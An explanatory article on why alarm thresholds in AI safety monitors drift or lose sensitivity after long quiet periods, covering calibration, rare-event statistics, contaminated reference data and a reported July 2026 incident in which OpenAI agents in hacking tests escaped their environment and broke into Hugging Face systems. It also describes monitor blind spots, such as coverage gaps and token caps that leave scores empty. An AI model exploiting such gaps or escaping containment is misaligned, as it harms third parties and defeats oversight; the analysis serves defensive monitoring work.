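# How alarm thresholds in AI monitoring systems drift after long quiet periods

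## How a monitor turns scores into alarms, and why its threshold is updated

AI monitoring means watching a system while it runs and alerting someone when an event looks dangerous. The AI may be the system being watched, such as a chatbot or a robot's controller, or it may be what watches another system, such as network traffic or cloud servers. In both cases, the monitor usually gives more suspicious events higher scores and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a cut-off called the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes the monitor less sensitive.

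Many operators recalibrate the threshold after first setting it, which means they recompute it, or the quantities it depends on, from newer data. That data may contain no severe failures (rare events far more harmful than even many false alarms), either because none occurred or because nobody noticed one. A stretch of operation with no recorded severe failure is called a quiet period. Over a long quiet period, repeated recalibration can gradually move the threshold far from its starting point, which is called threshold drift. How much harm this does in practice is unsettled. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published case in which a deployed monitor of a leading AI model missed a failure because its threshold had drifted, so the evidence consists of derivations, experiments and experience from other fields.

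### From an event to an alarm

A safety classifier in front of a chatbot, for example, is a model trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each event is one user's prompt, and the classifier scores it by estimating the probability that it is unsafe. Leong (2026) tested four such classifiers, ranging from 86 million to 9 billion parameters, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

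Next comes the comparison with the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, study detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) and give the rule in a form that fits many other monitors:

> τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x), over all x in C
>
> raise an alarm when s(x) > τ

Here C is a calibration set, a sample of prompts that the operator believes to be harmless, and α is the share of harmless prompts the operator will allow to trigger an alarm. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α at 1%, the threshold is set so that ten of them score above it, and the calculation uses no harmful prompts.

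An alarm then sets off a response. The filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) can block a prompt outright; if it lets the prompt through, the language model may still refuse, and a later check may block the finished answer. Other designs pass doubtful cases to a person. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) measured how much the design of this step matters, for language models that use outside tools. Adding a stage in which a local language model judged about a third of the requests cut the human review queue from 68.5% to 38.6% of 5,000 test requests. It also raised the number of harmless requests refused without any human look from 23 to 72. (The paper's counts imply that roughly seven in ten test requests were malicious, so the queue lengths themselves say little about a live service.)

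A monitor can also fail before it produces a score. Leong used three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro, as monitors and capped their output at 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because hidden reasoning had used up the tokens. Software that converts an empty reply into a default score will keep running without reporting the failure.

On a robot, the event is a moment within a task. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) takes in the camera image and the next few actions that the robot's control model proposes. One network scores the present risk from the image. Another predicts the state the proposed actions would lead to, and the monitor scores that state before the robot moves. Each score has its own threshold, calibrated on successful runs held back from training. The thresholds vary over the course of a run because scores can rise and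 fall with the phase of the task even when all goes well. If either score reaches its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, replan, switch to a fallback behaviour or ask a human for help. In trials on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the robot carry on, so they could compare several monitors on identical runs.

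### Counting the errors when failures are rare

A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless event, and a miss is a failure that raises no alarm. The detection rate is the share of failures of a given kind that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. The base rate is the share of all events that are failures. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a failure and the alarm.

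Delay matters much more for a robot arm than for a single prompt. Liu and colleagues measure it as the fraction of a failed run that has passed at the first alarm, and they count a miss as 1. In their simulations, an older method, Diff-DAgger, had an average delay of only 0.16. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from chance, so its early alarms were nearly worthless. Another method, FIPER, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 with a different robot controller, but its average delay was also 0.81, so even a correct alarm may come too late to prevent damage.

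When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor sees ten million events, of which one in 100,000 is a failure. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless events | 99,999 (false alarms) | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
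| All events | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

A monitor that never raises an alarm catches no failures, yet it classifies 99.999% of events correctly, compared with 99.0% for the working monitor. The working monitor catches 90 failures, but it raises about 1,100 alarms for each one. At a minute per alarm, reviewers would need about 1,670 hours to find all 90.

Real measurements show the same pattern in milder form. *VX-One* (2026) reports the daily results of a network-intrusion detector. On one day, 2,216 of 458,483 flows (connections between machines) were attacks. The detector caught 97.8% of the attacks and was 99.6% accurate overall, but only 55% of its alarms were real. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 99.5% accurate that day. On another day there were no attacks, so all of the roughly 800 alarms were false, yet accuracy was 99.85%.

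The false-alarm rate largely determines the workload of the people who answer alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, which sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day. If the true rate is 1.5%, they get 750. A test with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would hardly show that half-point difference.

Operators can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful events. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found that with a lower threshold, the system answered fewer harmful prompts but refused more legitimate requests. The best threshold also depended on the measure. A threshold of 0.60 was best for identifying harmful prompts, while 0.74 was best on a measure that counted final decisions on both harmful and safe prompts. Test collections make choosing a threshold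 look easier than it is, because their builders include many failures. The robot in the trials by Liu and colleagues, for example, failed in 25% to 50% of its runs, depending on the task. A monitor for a one-in-100,000 event needs a far lower false-alarm rate, which requires a threshold high in the tail of the harmless scores, where there are few calibration events.

### Why a threshold does not stay right

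If harmless events never changed, an operator would need to calibrate the threshold only once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a guarantee for the case where the m harmless events used for calibration and all future harmless events are drawn independently from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate will exceed its target by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)). For 10,000 calibration events and δ = 5%, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. That is large for a 1% target, but it shrinks as m grows.

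The assumption of one unchanging source fails in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated a jailbreak detector on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, with a false-alarm limit of 5%, and then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. Across four chat models, the actual false-alarm rate was between 12% and 27%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the safety classifiers Anthropic had built by January 2025, reports false alarms on 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set.

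A threshold set on one source of messages can be too low or too high for another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from another public log. Thresholds that held the second log to 1% flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat messages, so they were higher than a 1% limit on WildChat required and made the monitors needlessly less sensitive.

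All of these compare one body of text with another. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, followed a single source over time. The data were about one million English WildChat messages sent between April 2023 and April 2024 from 98,331 internet addresses, each of which Khilar treated as an account. Once a week, the monitor looked for a group of accounts whose messages were unusual when taken together and compared the group's score with a threshold. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks. Khilar kept the last 24 of the 56 weeks for testing. With thresholds set only from the early weeks, the monitor raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks. According to Khilar, this happened because the later weeks contained individual users more extreme than any in the calibration weeks, and because the traffic as a whole had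 moved far from any fixed reference.

Khilar then recomputed the thresholds from whole past weeks and compared each week's traffic with that of the four weeks before it. With a rolling window of eight weeks, one detector's false-alarm rate fell to 0.7%. The others stayed between 2.9% and 14.2%, so recalibration helped some designs much more than others. The sample is also small, and Khilar points out that even no false alarms in 24 weeks would be compatible with a true rate of about 12%. A single run on 17 later weeks, which had played no part in any design decision, is more persuasive. In that run, three detectors with thresholds set from earlier weeks had false-alarm rates of 1.8% to 1.9%. Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the intended rate.

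The monitor Leong measured watches the scores from a safety classifier instead of judging prompts itself. It raises an alarm when recent scores stop resembling a reference set, a sample that the monitor treats as normal. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the recent and reference scores. Leong set the alarm threshold by running harmless streams through the monitor and taking a high percentile of the largest gaps observed.

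On uniform harmless traffic, this monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Leong then imitated a production service with a mixture of 3,768 prompts that counted as harmless. About half came from a safety-training dataset, and the rest from assistant conversations, exchanges of several turns, creative writing and code. On this more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate rose to 23.4%, or 5.4 times the earlier figure. It fell to 2.6% after the monitor was recalibrated on a representative sample of the mixture.

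The experiment was limited to one classifier and a mixture of existing datasets, though a service's own log would have been better. Leong calls it exploratory because it fell short of the planned number of prompts. Leong had also removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the 23.4% excludes the classifier's own false alarms.

Even so, the two studies agree on the main point, and an operator whose alarms have increased fivefold or twelvefold has good reason to recalibrate. But Islam and Miranskyy (2026) report in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* that operators of cloud services rarely recalibrate continuously. They derive thresholds from historical data and leave them in place for long periods. Islam and Miranskyy tested detectors on four datasets, one of which holds four and a half months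 of production data from IBM's cloud, and found that static thresholds failed when the data shifted. When detectors scored very poorly on the IBM data, the cause was often unstable calibration rather than an inability to recognise anomalies. Monitors that do update their thresholds follow different rules. Some take the threshold from recent scores, some adjust it to the number of failures seen, and some accumulate evidence over time.

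### What counts as complacency

All the recalibrations above aimed at the false-alarm rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes that controlling this rate does not by itself limit misses. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' prompts, they controlled false alarms better, but the detector then missed most jailbreaks in some families, including families it ranked well above harmless prompts overall. Operators also face more pressure to reduce false alarms than misses. False alarms pile up in somebody's queue, whereas a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80%, in Leong's example, gives no error signal until somebody supplies the correct labels.

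It is tempting to define the problem as a threshold that creeps upward. That would be a mistake, because a threshold has meaning only in relation to the scores. Consider one severe failure, the same recording each time, which the monitor scores before and after a quiet period:

| | Alarm threshold | Score of the same failure | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moves | 50, then 60 | 90, then 100 | alarm |
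| Threshold stays | 50, then 50 | 90, then 45 | miss |

In the first row, a new version of the scoring model adds ten points to every score, and recalibration raises the threshold by ten, so the drift is harmless. In the second row, the threshold stays fixed, but the monitor scores events by their distance from a reference set that took in data resembling the failure during the quiet period. This is contamination, which means that abnormal data has entered what the monitor treats as normal or the calibration window (the span of past data from which it recomputes the threshold). The failure now gets an ordinary score, and an audit of the threshold alone would not reveal the problem.

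Complacency, then, is a fall in the detection rate, or a rise in the detection delay, for a fixed severe failure, caused by what the monitor learned in a quiet period. The notation of Tehabsim and colleagues makes the two routes explicit. They write the score as s(x; R), because it depends on the reference data R, and the threshold as τ(R, C), because it depends on both the reference data and the calibration data C. For a fixed failure x*, the quantity to watch is the margin

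> s(x*; R) − τ(R, C)

and the monitor raises an alarm only while the margin is positive. New calibration data can shrink it by lifting the threshold. New reference data can shrink it by lowering the score, by lifting the threshold, or both. For a monitor that needs several suspicious observations before it raises an alarm, a margin that is smaller but still positive can show up first as a longer delay.

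The clause about cause excludes many cases. If a robot's camera lens gets dirty and the monitor misses a dropped plate, the detection rate has fallen, but not because of complacency. The loss that Tehabsim and colleagues measured doesn't qualify either, because it came from replacing curated prompts with real ones, not from a quiet period. Distinguishing such cases from complacency requires a saved copy of a failure that can be scored before and after the quiet period with the same sensors and scoring model.

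## What a long period without alarms does and does not show

If a monitor records no severe failures for a year, that is evidence that such failures are uncommon, provided the monitor would have recorded any that happened. The evidence is weaker than it looks when the failure is rare, so it only partly supports an operator who concludes that severe failures have become too rare to justify a sensitive threshold.

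### How much risk a clean record leaves open

Suppose each of n trials fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. A trial could be a day of operation, a robot's run or a conversation. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, so the larger p is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for early trials of medical treatments, derives an upper limit for p by finding the value at which a clean record would have only a small probability. With that probability at 5%, the calculation is:

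> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n version, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting long series of operations without a death. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact upper limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

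After 300 quiet days, the limit is 0.99%. The record is therefore still compatible with a severe failure on one day in a hundred, which would mean about three failures in the next 300 days. An unreliable system can easily build up a clean record. For example, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required, as one condition for passing a robot skill, 100 test runs without a safety abort, such as the robot leaving its workspace. A skill that aborts in 1% of runs would meet this condition 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 3% of runs would meet it 5% of the time.

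Whether the remaining risk matters depends on how much a failure would cost. Suppose a severe failure costs $10 million, a working monitor would prevent the whole loss, and answering false alarms costs $5,000 a day. At a failure rate of 0.99% a day, the expected loss without the monitor is about $99,000 a day, roughly 20 times the cost of answering the alarms. The monitor pays for itself as long as failures occur more often than once in 2,000 days. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 6,000 quiet days, or more than 16 years.

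A clean record is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for safety tests of AI models by comparing two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a rate of 0.5% over 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards 0.05% over 0.1%. For 300 quiet days, the same formula gives a factor of 4.5 in favour of one failure in 200 days over one in 100. The factor is only 1.015 in favour of one in 20,000 over one in 10,000, so an operator unsure between those two rates would remain almost exactly as unsure. Kaur checked eight collections of safety tests and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

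### From an upper limit to an estimate

The 3/n limit is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The 3/n limit is 1.8%, although the old agent had caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a probability distribution describing one's beliefs about the risk before seeing the new data. With a prior centred on the old agent's rate, they estimate the new agent's rate at 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

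For failures that arrive over time, the convenient choice is a Gamma prior. Let λ be the average number of failures per day, with a prior density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). This prior has a mean of a/b and carries the same weight as having already seen a failures in b days. If failures arrive independently at the rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this probability gives the updated density:

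> λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × e^(−λT) = λ^(a−1) e^(−(b + T)λ)
>
> estimate before: a / b
>
> estimate after T quiet days: a / (b + T)

The result is another Gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. A quiet period should therefore lower the estimate, and a longer one should lower it further, but never to zero. The size of the drop depends on how much earlier experience the prior is based on. All three priors below start from an estimate of ten failures per 1,000 days and are updated with 300 quiet days.

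| Weight of the prior | New estimate per 1,000 days | 95% upper limit per 1,000 days | Chance of a failure in the next 365 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 failures in 50 days | 1.4 | 5.5 | 30% |
| 1 failure in 100 days | 2.5 | 7.5 | 48% |
| 5 failures in 500 days | 6.3 | 11.4 | 85% |

The same clean record can therefore imply anywhere from a 30% to an 85% chance of failure next year, depending on the prior. Winkler and colleagues found a similar spread even among priors that statisticians use to express no opinion. They argue that analysts should put their real information into the prior and report the whole distribution. In the $10 million example, the choice of prior doesn't matter, because even the lowest estimate in the table implies an expected loss of about $14,000 a day, nearly three times the cost of answering alarms.

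Treating the upper limit as an estimate may look cautious, but it can also make the first alarm after a long quiet period seem less credible than it is. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when the newborn daughter of one of the paper's three authors became the first to test positive. About one child in 250,000 has the disorder. If the 3/n limit is taken as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she had it is just under 2%. The paper's own estimate of the false-alarm rate, which drew on expert advice, gives 5.3%, about three times as high.

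### Why a long record can hold few independent trials

The limits and estimates so far assume that observations are independent, which is rarely true of monitoring data. In Khilar's study of chatbot traffic, one version of the monitor raised no false alarms in 960 windows, each a group of accounts from a single week. If the windows were independent, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share much of whatever made that week unusual. Khilar therefore treats the weeks as the independent trials, which gives the limit of about 12% mentioned earlier.

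Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. A standard approximation for n trials in groups of m is:

> effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. With 40 windows a week, a correlation of only 0.1 would make the 960 windows equivalent to about 196 independent ones and raise the limit to 1.5%. A correlation of 1 would make them equivalent to 24, one for each week.

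Dependence between days also means that failures can come in clusters. The 300 quiet days make up ten months of 30 days. If the days are independent, the record is compatible with a failure rate of 1% a day, at which 26% of months would have at least one failure, usually just one. But failures might instead have a single cause, such as a faulty software update, that lasts a whole month and produces a failure every day. Ten clean months are still compatible with 26% of months being bad, but each bad month would have 30 failures.

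Such common causes are easy to find. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous running as reasons why robot trials may be correlated. Leong notes that chatbot traffic arrives in long sessions and sudden spikes, and recommends sampling across separate sessions. Kaur describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all the tests. More tests would then add little information, because every result would depend on that strategy.

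### Four explanations of silence

A clean record also means little unless someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A quiet period for an AI monitor has four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened to the failure | What could reveal it |
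|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | There was no failure | A random audit that finds nothing |
| The monitor could not see | The failure got a low score, or none | A test with a known failure |
| The monitor was not watching | The failure occurred in activity outside its coverage | A list of what the monitor covers |
| Someone set the alarm aside | The failure raised an alarm, but nobody recorded it as severe | A review of closed alarms |

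A rule that recalibrates from the number of recorded failures gets the same input, zero, in all four cases, but only the first case is a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

If the monitor catches only a share d of failures, the probability of a recorded failure on any day is p × d, so the upper limit on p after n quiet days rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × d). After 300 quiet days, the limit is 1% a day if the monitor catches every failure, 2% if it catches half and 10% if it catches a tenth, and there is no limit if it catches none.

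### When the monitor cannot see

Silence is evidence about the monitor as well as about the failures. Suppose an operator knows from other sources that severe failures occur on average once every 100 days, and believes there is a 5% chance that the monitor is completely blind to them. If it is not blind, it catches every one. A working monitor would then stay silent for 300 days only if no failure occurred, which has a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%. A blind monitor would stay silent whatever happened. Bayes' rule gives:

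> P(blind, given 300 silent days) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−3)) ≈ 51%

The probability would be 13% after 100 silent days and 89% after 500. An operator in this position who took the silence as reassurance and raised the threshold would be concluding nearly the opposite of what they should.

The result depends heavily on knowing the failure rate. Suppose the operator has only the Gamma prior worth one failure in 100 days. A working monitor then has a 25% chance of staying silent for 300 days, because failures may be rarer than expected, so the silence raises the probability of blindness from 5% to only 17%. Because a blind monitor's silence contains no information about failures, allowing for that 17% raises the estimated failure rate from 2.5 to 3.8 per 1,000 days. If the operator instead knows that failures occur only once in 10,000 days, 300 days of silence raise the probability of blindness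 from 5% to 5.1%, and the operator learns almost nothing about whether the monitor is blind or how often failures occur.

A period with no alarms at all, not even false ones, is much easier to interpret. A monitor that scores 1,000 harmless events a day with a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about ten false alarms a day, so a single day without any would suggest that something had broken. A steady flow of false alarms shows that the monitor is running, but the monitor may still give a low score to the one kind of failure that matters.

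A monitor can stop detecting harmful prompts even if its threshold hasn't changed. Leong got empty replies from three reasoning models when their output was capped at 16 tokens. With a cap of 500 tokens, the same models gave valid scores to at least 99% of prompts, and every valid score for a harmful prompt was higher than those for harmless ones. The fault came to light because Leong's software scored empty replies as 1.0, the most unsafe value. In an early screening, 12 of 31 models seemed to flag everything, and Leong at first suspected a side effect of their training. If the software had treated empty replies as safe, the same fault would have let every harmful prompt through without an alarm. Leong presents this case as hypothetical and has no data on how common such tight caps are.

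A cap that is only slightly too low may be harder to notice. With OpenAI's o3, half of the replies to simple harmless prompts contained a valid score at a cap of 46 tokens. Harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier, needed a cap of 117 tokens for the same rate. At 80 tokens, the fitted curve implies valid scores for over 99% of the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the harmful ones received one. An operator who tested that monitor on ordinary traffic would therefore see almost no missing scores. Leong measured this gap only on o3, and the harmful prompts also differed in length and content, so their harmfulness may not be the cause. Leong advises operators to treat an empty reply as a monitor failure, never as a sign that the prompt was safe.

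### OpenAI's quiet record and the July 2026 incident

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI gave in March 2026 for agents that write and run code for its staff. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work). The latest version of the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

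If the trajectories were independent and the monitor caught everything, ten million of them without a top-severity alert would put the upper limit at three in ten million. Neither condition is likely to hold. The trajectories came from one company's agents, which share models, instructions and tools, so the effective sample is probably far smaller. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, but the rest could still be almost 10,000 trajectories in every ten million. OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real traffic, so the detection rate d is unknown. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, which suggests it can detect some misbehaviour. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence about well-hidden failures.

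In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. The company had for some time monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, but mainly in internal coding use rather than research workloads. The quiet record from March could therefore be accurate and still contain no information about the kind of activity in which the failure occurred. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the main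 weakness was the monitor's coverage rather than its ability to recognise problems. But the estimate is the company's own, and it concerns a system that OpenAI expanded after learning what had happened.

Other tools had raised alarms before the break-in. On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity in its research environment. Responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a test of hacking ability, which may have influenced that judgement. Another alert came on 5 July, after a shared internal service failed. Responders found that agents had compromised the service, so they took it offline and added restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July.

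Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI does not attribute the incident to threshold drift. The 27 June alarm did sound, and changing a threshold has no effect on activity that a monitor never scores. The company's account also does not establish that a run of harmless alerts had changed the responders' standard for taking one seriously. OpenAI has since changed its guidance and now expects responders to pause the activity if an alert is severe enough to page them and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false.

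## Thresholds calculated from recent scores

Many monitors set their thresholds without any record of past failures. They treat recent scores as mostly normal and place the threshold some distance above them. The threshold depends on how much ordinary scores vary, so a quiet period lowers it if the period was also calm, meaning that the scores of harmless events varied less than usual. The lower threshold first leads to more alarms. If it later leads to a missed failure, the reason is usually how people respond to those alarms.

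### Three ways to follow the scores

The simplest rule uses the mean and standard deviation of the last W scores:

> μ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_W) / W
>
> σ = √(Σ(sᵢ − μ)² / (W − 1))
>
> τ = μ + kσ

The operator chooses k. After each observation, the newest score replaces the oldest one in the window, and the monitor recomputes the threshold τ. Islam and Miranskyy used a variant that compares the average of a few recent scores with a longer window, and they searched automatically for the best settings for each group of cloud data. The best long windows ranged from 74 to 475 observations, and the best cut-offs were equivalent to a k between about 1.5 and 3.2. A setting that works on one system may therefore be badly wrong on another.

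An exponentially weighted rule needs no window. It stores a mean m and a variance v, and adjusts both slightly after each new score s:

> new v = (1 − λ) × (v + λ(s − m)²)
>
> new m = m + λ(s − m)
>
> τ = m + k√v

Here λ is a small number between 0 and 1. Each new score multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − λ, so old scores lose weight gradually instead of dropping out. With one score a minute and λ = 0.001, a score loses half its weight in about 11.5 hours.

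A rolling quantile ignores the mean and puts the threshold at a fixed rank among recent scores:

> τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the last W scores

Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* describes a commercial version for computer systems. Every day, the software sets the threshold to the 99th percentile of the previous seven days' minute-by-minute measurements, plus a multiple of their interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). By default, it raises an alarm only when measurements exceed the threshold in three minutes out of five.

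Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and calm reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. The thresholds then fall as follows:

| Rule | Before the calm | Calm scores have half the weight | Calm scores have all the weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rolling mean, k = 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Exponentially weighted, k = 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 (approached gradually) |
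| Rolling quantile, α = 1% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Once the threshold has settled at its lower level, false alarms are as frequent as before the calm, because the scores have fallen too. They increase when ordinary noise returns. With one score a minute, the rolling quantile would give about 14 false alarms a day before the calm and late in it, but about 176 a day just after it. A severe failure that scored the same as before would be easier to catch, because the threshold is lower.

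### How extra alarms lead to a missed failure

Suppose a monitor with a rolling mean and k = 4 goes through the same quiet period, and its staff react to what follows. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a severe failure that scores 6.

| Stage | σ in the window | k | Threshold | False alarms per day | Failure scoring 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Before the calm | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | alarm |
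| Late in the calm | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | alarm |
| Ordinary noise returns | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 33 | alarm |
| Staff double k | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.05 | alarm |
| Window refills with ordinary noise | 1 | 8 | 8 | almost none | miss |

Doubling k returns the threshold to 4, its level before the calm, and false alarms return to about one every three weeks. But once the window has filled with ordinary scores, the threshold rises to 8, which is too high. Nothing then prompts the staff to undo the change, because the monitor raises no false alarms. A fixed cap on the threshold would have prevented the miss.

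The staff could also have waited. With a seven-day window, false alarms would fall from 33 a day to about 12 after one day, 5 after two days and 1 after three and a half days, as noisier scores entered the window. But an operator who doesn't know that the quiet period caused the alarms has no reason to expect them to stop.

The example is hypothetical, but the adjustment in it is routine. New Relic's *Anomaly detection*, the guide to another monitoring product, explains that the software narrows the band of normal values when a metric stays in a tight range. It also advises customers to tune their thresholds according to how many standard deviations recent values were from the prediction. In its worked example, the current threshold is 7 deviations, and the company concludes that a value between 10 and 17 would fit better. Nothing suggests that the metric in that example had just been through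 a calm spell, and the advice is sensible for a stable metric. After a calm spell, though, the standard deviation is unusually small, so ordinary noise looks extreme when measured against it. In the table's third stage, a harmless score of 3.5 counts as 7 deviations.

Staff can reduce alarms without changing k by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for longer. In New Relic's example, a processor's load jumps to 90% for two minutes, which triggers no alert if the required duration is five minutes. A brief but severe failure could go unnoticed in the same way, even if the threshold is well set. New Relic recommends a fixed threshold instead of a learned one for events such as payment failures, where any failure matters.

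### Fitting the tail of the scores

A rolling quantile cannot estimate a false-alarm rate much smaller than one divided by the number of scores in the window. Seven days of minute-by-minute data contain 10,080 scores, so if only one harmless score in 100,000 should exceed the threshold, the threshold probably lies above every score in the window. Peaks-over-threshold detection estimates such a threshold by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it beyond them.

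The method comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics whose first results date from the 1920s. Statisticians turned to it after a storm surge in 1953 broke through dikes in the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Their problem was to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, although the records contained few waves near that height. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, adapted the method for data that arrives continuously. The initial calculation has four steps:

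1. Collect n scores, usually about 1,000, and choose a high entry level t. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile.
2. Take the N scores above t and subtract t from each. The differences are called excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ, which describes how spread out they are, and a shape γ, which describes how quickly large excesses become rare.
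4. Choose q, the acceptable probability that an ordinary score exceeds the alarm threshold, and calculate the threshold z that corresponds to it.

The generalised Pareto distribution is a good choice because the excesses over a high enough t approximately follow it for almost any distribution of scores. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large scores remain possible. If γ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

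The formula for z follows from multiplying two probabilities. A score exceeds t with a probability of about N/n, and a score above t also exceeds z with a probability given by the fitted distribution:

> P(score > z) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + γ(z − t)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Setting this equal to q and solving for z gives:

> z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1)

Suppose t = 10, σ = 2, γ = 0.2 and q = 0.0001, and 200 of the first 10,000 scores were above t. Then qn/N is 0.005 and the threshold is about 28.9. If none of the next 90,000 scores is above t, N is still 200 but n is 100,000, so qn/N rises to 0.05 and the threshold falls to about 18.2. The shape of the tail is unchanged, but the estimated share of scores above t is a tenth of what it was.

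This is the calm effect again, and staff could make the same mistake in response. If excesses resumed at their old rate, a threshold of 18.2 would give ten times as many false alarms as intended. Staff might then cut q to a tenth of its value, which would bring the threshold back to 28.9. But once excesses again made up 2% of the data, the smaller q would put the threshold at about 45.7. The system would then miss a failure scoring 35, which would have raised an alarm under the original settings. Some systems have an additional setting that staff could turn up. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, multiplies the fitted threshold by a constant.

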